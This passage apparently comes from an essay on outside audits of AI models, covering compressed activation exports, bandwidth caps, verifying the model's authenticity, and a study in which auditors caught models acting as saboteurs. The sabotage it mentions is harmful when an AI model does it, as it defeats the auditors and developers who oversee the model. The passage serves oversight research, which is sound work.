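Exporting that layer's activations needn't reveal much about the model's design. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over a reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. At two bytes each, the numbers for 3,000 replies would come to about 1.5 megabytes and take about two minutes to export under the illustrative cap of 1 gigabyte a day. The compression would also hide how many activations the layer has, a detail developers may want to protect. But an auditor who suspects the developer of substituting answers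 would need earlier layers as well as the late one, and some way to confirm that the numbers came from the real model.

The results also support the companies' claim that their own staff have an advantage. Training data and permission to train a model helped auditors at least as clearly as SAEs did, and companies have both from the start. But they could give an embedded evaluator either one, and an outsider could have read the saboteurs' transcripts as Bowman did. Companies have even less reason to refuse access for a fairness audit, because the auditor mainly needs a large number of free queries.
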